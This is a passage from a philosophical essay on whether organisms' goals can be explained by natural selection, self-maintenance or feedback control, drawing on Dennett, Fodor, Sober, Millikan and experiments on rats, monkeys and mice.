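The philosopher Jerry Fodor also thought Dennett was wrong to look to natural selection for an explanation of meaning. In *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin*, Fodor (1996) argued that the way minds are about things is quite different from anything in an account of adaptation. He did not think a theory of representation could rest on natural selection, which contains no representation. Dennett replied in *Granny versus mother nature* that this objection misses the best thing about Darwin's idea, which is that it explains how living things could come gradually from things that were not alive. Dennett thinks meaning could also come by small steps from what had no meaning.

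This is a good answer to the general principle that purpose cannot come from something without purpose. If a product could never have a feature that its source lacked, there would be no life on Earth. But this answer doesn't show what the small steps towards purpose were, and Fodor could reasonably ask for them.

But the answer also weakens Dennett's argument about the robot. If purpose can begin where there was none before, then ours may have begun with us or our ancestors and need not come from anyone else. Dennett's argument works only if goals are passed down from designer to designed, like orders, and in that case nobody originally gave us ours. Dennett might accept this, since he denies that anyone has original purposes in the strong sense that Searle and Fodor have in mind. Most people would take it as a reason to doubt that goals are passed down this way.

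Dennett's comparison between us and the robot is stronger. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to take over the farm, but she becomes a dentist. Nobody would say that her wants are really her parents', or that when she is hungry she is only carrying out their plan that she should eat. So a goal isn't borrowed just because somebody made its owner for a purpose. A critic who thinks the robot's goals are borrowed and the daughter's are not has to point to some other difference between them. Searle would say that she is conscious, and Jonas that she has needs. Either may be right, but then the argument no longer depends on what the engineer wanted.

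### Why this animal has its set point

An engineer turns the dial on a particular thermostat, but the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that selection does not adjust any particular animal in this way. If a school admits only children who can read, its entrance test explains why everybody in the classroom can read, but not why Sam can, because he could read before he took it. Similarly, selection explains why a population consists of animals with set points near 37°C, but not why any one of them has the set point it has. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) puts the claim exactly: selection cannot explain why an individual has its traits rather than that same individual having different ones.

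The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection does more than sort existing variants, because when it works in stages it changes which variants are likely to arise next. Suppose that good temperature control needs two mutations, that the second is useless without the first, and that the second turns up in one birth in a million. If ten of the million animals born in each generation carry the first mutation, we should expect to wait about 100,000 generations for an animal with both. If selection has already spread the first mutation through the whole population, we should expect one in every generation. The earlier selection therefore helps to explain how the new combination came about, unlike a school's entrance test, which doesn't produce new readers.

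Sober's defenders can accept all this. Selection explains why there is an animal with both mutations, but they deny only that it explains why this particular animal has them. If selection had gone differently, this animal's parents would probably never have met, and it would not have existed, rather than growing up with a different set point. *No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions* calls Sober's position the Negative View, and notes that opponents such as Neander usually argue against it with imagined episodes of evolution like the one above.

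It is odd for the scope of a biological theory to depend on whether an animal could have had different parents. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) attributes this dependence to a faulty test of what can count as part of an explanation, and concludes that the argument for the Negative View fails. According to one argument for the opposing view, past selection helps to explain why a person exists, and whatever explains why she exists helps to explain why she has her traits. Birch objects that, by this reasoning, her ancestors' advantage in having an appendix would help to explain why she has an opposable thumb.

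The argument from the engineer probably doesn't depend much on who is right. If Sober is right, a fox has her set point because she grew from a particular egg and sperm, and her parents had theirs for the same sort of reason. This is a series of causes, like the hens and eggs, in which nobody has to want the outcome. Selection explains why the series contains foxes that keep warm rather than foxes that chill themselves.

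Sober's view is a bigger problem for Dennett. Dennett says that selection made us in the way the sleeper made his robot, but the sleeper determined how his particular robot would work, and on Sober's view selection never determined how any particular person would. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* examines this weakness and considers whether the biology supports the step from "selection designed us" to "our purposes are derived".

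### Goals that always occur together

A selection history can explain a goal only if there is a fact about which goal selection favoured. Fodor came to doubt that there is. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, an essay for the London Review of Books, he pointed out that it is creatures that live, struggle and die, whereas the theory is supposed to explain their traits. Suppose that in some pond every small dark moving thing is a fly. A frog that strikes at flies and a frog that strikes at small dark moving things will eat the same meals and leave the same number of young. Philosophers call such traits coextensive, because whatever has one has the other.

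When two traits occur together, we can say that selection favoured one of them only by saying what would have happened if they had occurred separately. An engineer could tell us which trait she intended, but selection has no intentions. Fodor considered whether laws of nature could settle the question instead, but thought there were no suitable laws about which traits succeed. He concluded that nothing makes it true that selection favoured one trait and not the other.

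Sober treats this conclusion as a sign that one of Fodor's premises must be false, since it would mean that biologists' experiments on what selection favours are a waste of time. His book describes a toy that supplies a simple reply. It is a box of balls with several layers of holes, which get smaller from each layer to the one below, and the smallest balls happen to be green. When a child shakes the box, only green balls reach the bottom. They get there because they are small, not because they are green. We can know this from how holes work, without needing a law about toys or asking what the manufacturer intended.

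The frog's stomach works a little like the holes. The fly's protein nourishes the frog and its dark colour doesn't, so the frog's ancestors survived because flies fed them, even if no frog in that pond ever struck at anything else. This seems enough to answer Fodor in such cases, but it doesn't give the strike a perfectly definite goal. We could still say that the frog is after flies, food or protein, since each description names something that helped its ancestors survive.

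The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks this much vagueness is acceptable. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) warns against confusing a history we know little about with one that has no definite facts. She allows that what selection favoured is often unclear at the edges, but thinks it is mostly definite within fairly narrow limits. Dennett disagrees, and holds that when two readings of what a trait is for are equally well supported, no further fact settles which is right.

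Millikan also shows how a history can provide a standard. The maker of a clothes dryer supplies a circuit diagram because the dryer may one day stop matching it. The diagram helps with repairs because it records how the maker intended the dryer to work. For a fox born with a loop that chilled her in the cold, the history of her ancestors could provide a similar standard, and we could call her loop faulty without mentioning anybody's wishes. Searle would answer that a history contains only what happened, not what ought to happen. He is right that nobody drew up the standard. But we could not tell from the heater's equation that crossed wires were a mistake, and facts about ancestors are at least the right kind of addition, because they separate the working loops from the faulty ones.

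They can also disagree with the feedback account about what a goal is. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down each day to keep the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with a lamp can show that the plankton are controlling light. Wright thought the behaviour was useful because it kept their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it more likely helps them avoid predators. Either way, light is not what keeps them alive. Even with their control loops working perfectly, an experimenter could change the light and bring the plankton to a depth where there were predatory fish.

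## Living things as systems that maintain themselves

Those fish would be dangerous to the plankton whatever had happened to the plankton's ancestors. We can explain the danger just by knowing what keeps such an animal alive today. Some philosophers think that an organism's purposes also come from what keeps it alive. They hold that a living thing exists only because of what it does, and that this gives it needs. The needs are its own, since an animal needs food whether or not anybody wants it to survive.

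### Kant's tree and Jonas's idea of need

Kant thought that every part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others, unlike the wheels of a watch, which do not make one another. A tree produces its leaves, but the leaves also feed the tree, and it will die if it is repeatedly stripped of them. Kant described such a thing as both cause and effect of itself, in the sense that this year's leaves feed the wood that will grow next year's leaves.

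Nahas finds two questions in Kant's discussion. The first is how matter could fall into such an intricate arrangement, which we can also ask about a watch. The second is why living things behave as though they had goals. Many people credit Darwin with answering the first question, but they can still ask the second.

Jonas thought that goals came from need, and his argument about the torpedo relied on the claim that organisms have needs and torpedoes do not. He meant that an organism exists only through its own activity. A fox that stops breathing and digesting will soon no longer be a fox, whereas an unplugged thermostat will still be a thermostat after a year in a drawer.

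A frozen embryo is one awkward case, because it does nothing for years and can still grow into a child. But earlier activity built its structure, and the cold only stops that structure from decaying. Once thawed, the embryo must become active again or die. Jonas's contrast is therefore better stated in terms of repair. Organisms and thermostats both decay, but an organism's activity repairs it, while running a thermostat only wears it out.

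### What closure means in a cell

In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this idea a more exact form, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and marks itself off from its surroundings. Their main example was the cell. Nahas compares an autopoietic system to one of Ashby's machines whose essential variable is its own unity.

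The philosopher of biology Matteo Mossio and his colleagues, whose work Nahas describes, restate the idea in terms of constraints. A constraint steers a process and does not change while the process takes place. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unaltered, although it eventually wears out. A set of constraints has organisational closure if each depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. A cell with closure still has to take in food and give off heat, but it makes the constraints that steer its chemistry itself.

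In a bacterium, the dependence runs roughly like this:

| Part | What it steers | What rebuilds it | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Which molecules get in and out | Enzymes that make fats | The contents leak away and reactions slow down |
| Enzymes | Which reactions run fast | Ribosomes, which assemble proteins | The cell gets no energy from food and makes no new membrane |
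| Ribosomes | How the pieces of a protein join up | Enzymes and older ribosomes | Nothing replaces the enzymes that wear out |
| DNA | Which proteins the ribosomes make | Enzymes that copy and repair it | The ribosomes run out of instructions |

Metabolism, the reactions that turn food into energy and building material, has no row because all these parts control it.

A mature human red blood cell lacks closure. It has a membrane, enzymes and a working metabolism, but it has lost its DNA and ribosomes, so it cannot make new enzymes. It lasts about four months. The body, which does have closure, makes about two million new red blood cells every second.

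A simple model with invented numbers shows how much work it takes for a cell to stay the same. Suppose a cell has 100 units of enzymes and 100 units of membrane, and loses a tenth of each every hour. The enzymes build new membrane, and the membrane holds in the raw materials for new enzymes, so the production of each depends on the amount of the other:

```
enzymes next hour  = 0.9 × enzymes  + 0.1 × membrane
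membrane next hour = 0.9 × membrane + 0.1 × enzymes
```

With 100 units of each, ten decay every hour and ten new ones replace them, so nothing seems to be happening from the outside. If the food runs out and production stops, only about 8 units of each will be left after a day.

### The controller's set point and the cell's need

This cell maintains itself, but it does not fully recover from injury. Suppose something destroys half of its membrane. The enzymes rebuild some of it, but meanwhile the cell makes fewer enzymes, until there are 75 units of each. A second injury of the same kind brings both down to about 56, and a third to about 42. After each injury, the parts keep producing one another at the new, lower level.

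A control loop solves this problem. Suppose the cell senses how much membrane it has and, for every unit it is short of 100, makes an extra fifth of a unit each hour. A day after losing half its membrane, it is back to about 98 units of membrane and 96 of enzymes.

Suppose that a cell with less than 40 units of membrane leaks and dies. A loop with a set point of 30 would control the membrane just as well as a loop with a set point of 100, but it would kill the cell. The set point of 30 is wrong because the rest of the cell cannot last at that level, not because of anything in the loop itself. The sensor would then fail too, because the cell has to keep rebuilding it.

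Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007), in *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, describe regulation in organisms in much this way. They divide a control system into a performer, which does the work, and a controller, which checks the result against a goal. The controller itself does not need the goal-state, which matters because other processes depend on it and the whole organism depends on those processes. They point out that people built a thermostat's goal into it, but in simple organisms the genes determine the goal, which stays the same throughout life and across the species.

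If this is right, something outside an organism's control loop does explain why the loop's set point matters, as the argument from the engineer assumes. But this premise is harmless here, because the explanation lies in the rest of the organism, which does not have to want anything.

Auletta and colleagues also think that the needs of the whole determine which chemical processes count as equivalent. The bacterial enzyme RNase P trims molecules that the cell uses to build proteins. The versions in *E. coli* and *B. subtilis* have different shapes and behave differently in a test tube. Yet when a European team exchanged them in living bacteria, each did the other's job, at least under standard growth conditions. The team suspected that the two versions share some essential features. Auletta and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, and that the enzymes are equivalent because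 either one does what the cell needs. They may be right, but a central heating system can also work with a pump from another manufacturer, so being able to exchange parts doesn't show that a system has purposes of its own.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, explain more directly why ordinary feedback falls short of agency. Someone outside a thermostat decides what it senses, what it can act on and what counts as success. An organism builds and maintains its own means of sensing and acting, and can sometimes alter them. López-Díaz and Gershenson think agency in living things rests on this self-maintenance, but also requires an organism to act in the light of what may happen later.

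López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest an index of how far a system maintains its own controls. An investigator lists the parts that connect signals with responses and weights each one by how much the system's survival depends on it. The index is the share of the total weight that belongs to working parts the system maintains for itself. A thermostat would score zero, and a healthy person would presumably score close to one. A person whose pacemaker carried a fifth of the weight would score 0.8. The index can't be measuring how far her goals are her own, because nobody would conclude that a fifth of them belonged to the pacemaker's manufacturer. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer the index as a first approximation and recommend reporting the evidence about each part separately.

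### Flames and storms

A candle flame helps maintain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, and a hurricane does so by drawing in the warm, moist air that keeps it turning. If maintaining itself is enough to give a bacterium a purpose, perhaps flames and hurricanes have purposes too.

The usual reply is that flames and storms produce too little of what they depend on. A flame produces heat and a current of air, but not the wick. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that flames and whirlpools do not make and repair the constraints that sustain them. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add that living things make their own components and actively separate themselves from their surroundings, for example by building a membrane. Mossio and Leonardo Bich say that the weather cycle has no unity, so there is no single thing for it to maintain.

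Closure requires at least two constraints that depend on each other, so the definition does exclude a flame that maintains only its own current of air. But it is hard to see why two such constraints should amount to a purpose if one that sustains itself does not. A more important difference seems to be how the flame and the bacterium respond when supplies run low. A flame running out of wax burns lower, while a bacterium running out of one sugar may swim towards more of it or start making the enzymes to digest another. The reply therefore works best if it keeps feedback in the account, because self-maintenance gives the bacterium something to lose and its control loops act to prevent the loss.

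A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger acts to keep itself running, but a flat battery would do it no harm.

### What an organism's goal is

Philosophers who agree that organisms have purposes of their own disagree about what those purposes are. Mossio and his colleagues hold what Nahas calls the autonomy theory. On this theory, an organism exists because of what it does, and its purpose is to go on existing. Its parts have functions because they contribute to its continued existence. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helps keep the body, and therefore the heart, in existence. The theory does not require the future to affect the present, because yesterday's pumping explains why the heart is still there today. On this theory, only the whole organism has an intrinsic purpose, and the heart's purpose is extrinsic because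 it comes from the body.

The ecological account, which Nahas takes from the philosophers Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda, begins with behaviour. An organism has a goal if it can reliably bring about some state of affairs in varied circumstances by drawing on its various abilities. In an example from the psychologist William James, iron filings drawn to a magnet press for ever against a card placed in between, but Romeo finds a way round a wall built between him and Juliet. Juliet's whereabouts explain his route, because if she had lived in another part of Verona, he would have gone there.

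Defenders of the ecological account do not try to derive goals from anything simpler. They compare a goal to the viscosity of a liquid. A physicist can use viscosity to explain how syrup flows without describing the syrup's molecules, and they think a biologist can use goals in the same way.

Nahas thinks each account's advantages come with drawbacks. The autonomy theory is meant to explain how anything could have a purpose, but it allows only one purpose, which is to continue existing. The ecological account can accommodate Romeo, but it takes the idea of a goal for granted. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to end the regress of designers, because the critic wants to know where goals come from. The robot vacuum cleaner also finds a way round a chair to reach its charger, so this kind of behaviour is not clearly limited to living things.

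Nahas nevertheless builds on the ecological account. He argues that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life, and that this way of life makes the agent's many goals fit together.

### Salmon and smokers

Living things pursue goals other than survival. Salmon swim upriver to spawn, and the effort kills them. People smoke, which shortens their lives, and whistle, which doesn't affect how long they live.

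An autonomy theorist can say that many activities help survival indirectly. Play, for instance, may teach a young animal skills it will need. This reply does not account for the salmon, because spawning does not help the fish survive even indirectly. We could say instead that the whole lineage maintains itself, and the lineage does depend on spawning. But Nahas points out that the purpose might then belong to the lineage and not to the fish.

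Barandiaran and Rama give a different answer. They argue that an animal with a nervous system has more than its body to maintain, and that a person's habits support one another much as the parts of a cell do. Each time she acts on a habit, she strengthens it, which makes her more likely to act on it again. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but they think that a complex network of habits gives a person an identity. In their view, the highest goal of her behaviour is to maintain that network, a goal they distinguish from keeping her metabolism going.

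Other goals nest inside this one. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in his favourite kind of glass. He looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, then goes to a shop, and finally gets some at a café. Each search is a means to the drink, and the drink is a means to feeling at ease with his friends. Smoking a cigarette could likewise serve a smoker's wider goals, even though it harms her lungs.

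Nahas criticises an earlier version of this idea, which Barandiaran helped to develop, in which a pattern of action has the purpose of keeping itself going. Someone who waves at a waiter wants the waiter's attention and is not trying to make sure he can wave again. Nahas also objects that the purpose would belong to the pattern and not to the person. The clearest example would be alien hand syndrome, a disorder in which someone's hand acts against her will.

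Barandiaran and Rama avoid much of this by giving the highest goal to the web as a whole. But people sometimes want to break up the web. A woman may leave her job, her town and her church because she dislikes the person they have made her. We could say that some deeper part of the web survived and led to her decision, but if we can always say this, it is hard to know what would count against the theory. Barandiaran and Rama also leave aside how the body's needs get into the web. They would have to explain this to account for thirst, which doesn't seem to be just a habit.

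### From "must" to "ought"

The philosopher Luca Corti, whose objection Nahas reports, denies that we can infer that an animal's heart ought to pump from the fact that the animal needs it to pump to go on living. He allows that autonomy theorists may be right about what an organism depends on, but he thinks facts about dependence are neutral. A candle needs oxygen to go on burning, but we don't infer that it ought to have oxygen. To get an "ought", autonomy theorists would have to show that an organism's existence has value, and Corti finds nothing in their theory that does so.

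In 1972 Maturana and Varela would have agreed with him. They thought that observers added purpose when they described a living system, and that it explained nothing about how the system worked. Varela changed his mind after reading Jonas. In a paper with Andreas Weber, published the year after Varela's death, he accepted Jonas's view that we know purpose from our own case and can recognise it in other living things. According to Nahas, Varela's account of how a cell is organised stayed the same. So one can accept everything about closure and still deny that cells have purposes. An appeal to experience persuaded Varela, but many scientists would not count that as an explanation.

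Barandiaran and Rama look for the "ought" in how an organism's activities depend on one another. When a man reaches for a refrigerator door, his arm can reach it only if his legs hold him up. If they give way, something has gone wrong by the standard of his own activity.

Barandiaran and Rama test this idea on a mistake that babies make between about eight and twelve months of age. An adult hides a toy in one place, A, at least three times, and the baby finds it each time. Then the adult hides it in another place, B, while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby reaches for A again. More trials at A make the mistake more likely, and babies who stand for the trial at B do better than babies who sit. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the habit of going to A conflicts with the goal of getting the toy.

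Barandiaran and Rama need the baby, and not just the experimenter, to treat the result as a failure. There is some evidence that it does, since babies look at other people more just after searching in the wrong place. Psychologists have also told Barandiaran and Rama that babies sometimes go straight on to B, though the two found little published record of it. A thermostat with a broken heater shows no such reaction. But an engineer could build a machine that registered its failures and tried something else, and Barandiaran and Rama would still say that its goals came from its designer. So a baby's reaction to failure is evidence that it has a goal, but on their theory the goal is the baby's own because the baby maintains itself. That brings us back to Corti's objection.

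Corti seems right that self-maintenance doesn't show that any organism ought to survive. A doctor can say what is good for a tumour without thinking that the tumour ought to have it. But the answer to the argument from the engineer may not need so strong an "ought". A naval commander's orders provide a standard by which the torpedo succeeds or fails, without showing that the target ship ought to sink. An organism's dependence on its own activity can provide such a standard too.

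Every organism eventually dies, so one might ask why that standard should be survival and not death. Barandiaran and Rama raise this as a problem for anyone who defines a goal simply as the state that a system tends towards. An autonomy theorist can answer that the fox is here today because her activity has kept her alive, not because that activity will one day fail to do so.

### How the first one began

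A woman turns her thermostat to 20 because she dislikes being cold. Her body cannot last if it gets too cold, and it still exists because of activities such as shivering and putting on the heating. This explains whose need the warmth serves without appealing to another designer, but it doesn't explain why a loop in her brain holds her at 37 degrees when 36.5 would also keep her alive. We still need her inheritance, and so natural selection, to explain that.

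Self-maintenance also doesn't explain how she began, since a thing must exist before it can maintain itself. She grew from a cell that her mother's body made, and that cell came from earlier cells. This series is as harmless as the imaginary one of hens and eggs. Unlike that one, however, it had a beginning, and nobody knows how the first self-maintaining system arose. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that biologists still cannot build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

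López-Díaz and Gershenson describe some simpler chemical systems, ordered by how much of a cell's organisation each one has. A single reaction has none. In some systems, the products of earlier reactions affect later ones, but the system does not maintain itself. In others, two processes keep each other going. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon imagined a system of this sort, which he called an autogen. Its chemicals speed up one another's production and also form a shell that keeps them together. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that life need not have passed through these stages in this order.

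They also think that selection could have begun before anything fully maintained itself. It would have needed only chemical patterns that varied, some of which lasted better than others, and something that rebuilt them. In that case, there may have been no definite moment when the first purpose appeared. How such chemistry became a cell is a hard question, but answering it doesn't require a designer who intended it.

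## Whether feedback can explain action aimed at future or absent things

Taylor's objection to the feedback account of purpose is that people often look for things that are not there, so nothing coming from the goal can be guiding them. A homing torpedo can follow a ship because the ship makes a noise. But if a woman drops her keys down a drain without noticing and later searches her coat, bag and kitchen for them, no signal from the keys reaches her.

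The objection does damage the 1943 paper, which held that some signal from the goal must direct purposeful behaviour at some time. Later feedback theorists dropped this requirement. In *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, the goal is a value stored inside the system and compared with what the system senses now. When a driver presses the "set" button at 65 miles an hour, the cruise control stores a signal for that speed. If the next hill is too steep for the car to reach 65, the stored signal will still keep opening the throttle. The woman has a set point (keys in hand) and senses an empty hand. Neither the keys nor any future moment has to act on her. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* similarly says that past experience, not a future event, guides people who look for misplaced car keys.

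This reply explains why she starts searching and why she would stop if she found the keys, but not why she tries the coat first. Her hand is equally empty in every room, so the error is the same everywhere and can't direct her to the coat. She could search at random, as the homeostat's switches do, but she goes to the coat because she remembers putting the keys there. Taylor's own account of purpose required belief as well as desire, and a set point seems to correspond only to desire.

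She will also eventually give up and call a locksmith, whereas the cruise control holds the throttle open for as long as the hill lasts. Barandiaran and Rama count sensibly giving up as one of the proper ways for goal-directed behaviour to end.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

If goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to reach an outcome, it is hard to say what makes behaviour goal-directed when it never reaches that outcome. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure. A machine with badly damped feedback might overshoot its target every time, and we would still want to say that it was aiming at the target. Similarly, Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a malfunctioning system may return to the wrong state so reliably that a purely behavioural test would count that state as its goal.

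Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Its crouching would fit a cat waiting for a bird just as well. The natural reply is that we can tell the cat was waiting for a mouse because it would have chased one if one had appeared. This test fails if the cat's owner would have brought in some salmon at that moment, because the cat would then have forgotten the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. The test also finds too many goals, since the cat would have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, and it wasn't waiting for cream.

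Adding the condition that no obstacle interferes doesn't fix the test, because nobody could list every possible obstacle. If we define an obstacle as anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, we have said only that the cat would catch it unless it didn't. Tugby compares the cat to an electric wire, which can be live even if a safety device would cut the current the instant anyone touched it. He suggests that being directed at a goal may be a real property of the cat that explains what it would do in various circumstances, rather than just a summary of that behaviour.

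A feedback theorist can agree and say that the property is having a certain internal set point. Tugby mentions a similar proposal, that goal-directed systems contain representations of their goals, but he finds it hard to see how simple systems could literally represent anything. The heater made from a constant supply and a brake supports his doubt, because it holds a temperature that it doesn't store. Animals may be different, and an experimenter can investigate this by changing how much an animal wants something while that thing is absent, then watching what the animal does.

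### Rats that go off their food

In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Then, with no lever present, they made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for and others ill after eating the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

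The lever had to produce nothing in this last stage, because otherwise the rats could have learned from new feedback that pressing brought a food they now disliked. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. If training had merely linked the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, both groups should have pressed equally. The rats must have learned separately that the lever brought a particular food and that this food was now bad, and then combined the two.

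In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After they made one food unappealing by pairing it with illness, the rats did less of the action that used to produce it and kept doing the other. So the illness had not just made them sluggish or averse to the test box.

The result depends on how much the rats have practised. In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982), Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The aversion reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect on the second, which kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists in this field call the first sort of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit. The two seem to depend on partly different brain circuits. In 2004, Henry Yin, later a defender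 of the hierarchy of control loops, found with Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine that rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stayed sensitive to the food's value after training that had turned other rats' pressing into a habit. Whether practice has the same effect in people is less clear. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining.

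Powers could explain the first result with his equation for a rat that works for food, in which pressing is proportional to how far the rat's food supply falls short of its set point. If illness lowers the set point for those pellets to zero, the pressing should stop. He could also explain the rats with two actions, provided that each food's loop drives the right action. But then the rat's wiring has to register which action brings which food, and that is knowledge of a consequence, however slight. Explaining the habitual rats takes a further assumption, perhaps that pressing the lever has become the goal of a separate loop.

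Byrnes cites an anecdote from Dickinson as evidence against Slime Mold Time Mold's theory, in which loops for bodily needs vote directly for actions. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson enjoyed some watermelon and later made himself ill with too much wine. The next day he went looking for more watermelon and didn't discover that it now disgusted him until he got to it. Balleine and Dickinson found the same effect in rats in 1991. After a single bout of illness, rats worked less for a food only if they had tasted it again since. Their bodies had already acquired the aversion, but their lever pressing depended on how good they remembered the food to be.

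These experiments are good evidence that some actions depend on a stored record of an absent outcome and its value. A thermostat's set point is also a stored record, but a thermostat doesn't keep a separate record of what its heater brings about.

### Reaching without feeling the arm

Outcome devaluation shows what an animal has learned about an action's consequences, but not how the movement reaches its target. In *Processes controlling arm movements in monkeys* (1978), Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi trained monkeys to point the forearm at a small light and hold it there for about a second. The arm turned at the elbow in a splint, and the room was dark so that the monkeys could not see their arm. After surgeons cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the arm to the spinal cord, the monkeys could still point at the light.

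On some trials, a motor pushed the forearm to a new position after the light came on but before the monkey began to move. The monkey could neither see nor feel that its arm had moved, but it still ended up pointing at the light. So it wasn't using sensory feedback from the arm. It also can't have been replaying a fixed series of pushes, because the same pushes from a different starting position would have taken the arm to a different place.

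Polit and Bizzi's explanation was that muscles behave like springs. The muscles that bend the elbow pull against those that straighten it, and the arm comes to rest where the pulls balance. If a₁ and a₂ are the angles to which the two sets of muscles would each bring the elbow by themselves, and k₁ and k₂ are their stiffnesses, the arm settles at

```
elbow angle = (k₁ a₁ + k₂ a₂) / (k₁ + k₂)
```

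With a₁ at 20 degrees and a₂ at 140, equal stiffnesses bring the elbow to 80 degrees, and doubling k₂ brings it to 100. The arm moves to that angle from any starting position. The formula has the same form as the one for the temperature of the heated room. But the room's heater needs a sensor, whereas springs correct a displacement by being stretched. Someone who classifies systems only by how they respond to disturbances will say that the arm has a goal, while someone who thinks that feedback requires a measurement will say that the monkey chose an end position and the arm's mechanics produced the movement.

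Bizzi and colleagues later found that the balance point moves gradually. In *Posture control and trajectory formation during arm movement* (1984), they carried a monkey's arm to the target at the start of a movement and released it. The arm moved back towards its starting point, then returned to the target. Evidently, the brain was still moving the balance point towards the target when the arm was released.

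When Polit and Bizzi moved the apparatus so that the elbow was in an unfamiliar place relative to the body, monkeys with normal sensation adjusted, but monkeys without sensation missed the target. Without feedback, a monkey can reach a target as long as the arrangement it learned hasn't changed.

### Drinking before the blood changes

Acting on a prediction, before any error has been measured, is known as feed-forward. We can add it to the proportional heater by fitting a second sensor outdoors. Since h measures how fast heat leaks out, the heater can work out in advance how much it will need:

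```
heat = h(r − T_out) + K(r − T)
```

The first term is feed-forward and the second is the feedback from before. With the same numbers and 0 degrees outside, the first term supplies 20 units and holds the room at exactly 20 degrees. But if opening a window makes the room lose 1.5 units per degree, the prediction is wrong and only the second term can make up for it.

| Heater | Window shut | Window open |
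|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 18 degrees | 17.1 degrees |
| Feed-forward only | 20 degrees | 13.3 degrees |
| Both | 20 degrees | 19 degrees |

Feed-forward therefore removes the errors that the system can predict, and feedback reduces the rest. A device that uses both has to contain a figure for the leak as well as a set point.

Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, gives the example of an animal that curls up in cold air before its body starts to cool. Animals also curl up to sleep, when they will produce less heat. Higher centres in the brain prompt such actions, and they can also raise or lower a set point to suit what is coming, an adjustment physiologists call allostasis.

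*Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (2016), by Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues, describes recordings from neurons that promote thirst in mice. When a thirsty mouse drank, these neurons quietened within about a minute, although water takes about ten minutes to change the blood. When a mouse ate, they became more active before the food could have affected its blood. Cooling the mouth also quietened them, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst. In a 2019 study, thirsty mice drank salt water. The neurons quietened as they would for fresh water, but became active again within minutes, once the gut had signalled the presence of salt.

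A feedback theorist can fairly say that this only adds sensors. The neurons respond to water in the mouth now, and they work as a forecast only because water in the mouth usually ends up in the blood. Nothing in the mouse has to represent what its blood will be like in ten minutes, and the gut soon corrects the forecast if it is wrong.

In *Clock-driven vasopressin neurotransmission mediates anticipatory thirst prior to sleep* (2016), Claire Gizowski and colleagues studied a case without even this sort of signal. Mice drink more in the last two hours before they sleep, although their blood shows no need for it, and mice that cannot do so are dehydrated by the time they wake. The researchers traced this drinking to the brain's daily clock, which excites thirst neurons at that hour. The effect is rather like raising a set point in advance. But a timer that turns up the heating at six in the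 morning does the same without foreseeing anything, so anticipation alone doesn't show that an animal represents a goal.

### Not drinking now

Byrnes gives an everyday case that is harder for the feedback account. He sometimes doesn't drink water now so that he won't have to find a toilet later. His bladder is comfortable now, so a loop controlling it would have zero error. He asks why this loop isn't inactive if loops act only on their errors.

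Suppose a thirsty woman is about to board a coach that has no toilet, and we can add up her discomfort in invented units.

| How far ahead she looks | Total discomfort if she drinks | Total discomfort if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 3 |
| 3 hours | 9 | 6 |

She should drink if she looks one or two hours ahead, but not if she looks three hours ahead. Everything she can sense about her body is the same in all three rows.

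The feedback theorist's best reply is that a feedback loop can include prediction. The 1943 classification already included predictive feedback, with the example of a cat that runs to where the mouse will be. Engineers now build controllers that use a model of the system to predict the results of several possible actions, carry out the first step of the best one, measure what happened and start again. The woman may well work like this, since she will go into a café and order a glass of water if the coach breaks down outside one.

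This does not settle the dispute, because the cat's chase is a much easier case than the woman's. The cat can see the mouse, is some distance from it, and only has to project the mouse's path a little way ahead. The woman compares two futures, at most one of which will happen. If she doesn't drink, the discomfort she avoided will never exist for her to measure, so she must work out the gap that drives her.

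A defender might answer that the woman acquired her model of the journey by feedback, since every uncomfortable coach trip corrected her expectations. That is plausible, and the monkeys that missed the target show what can happen when such correction stops. But how she acquired the model doesn't settle how it works now, and defenders of feedback usually make this distinction themselves. Byrnes also observes that people learn many things that belong to no particular bodily loop, such as how to spell. The woman's knowledge that this coach has no toilet is similar, because it was no use to any of her loops until she thought of drinking.

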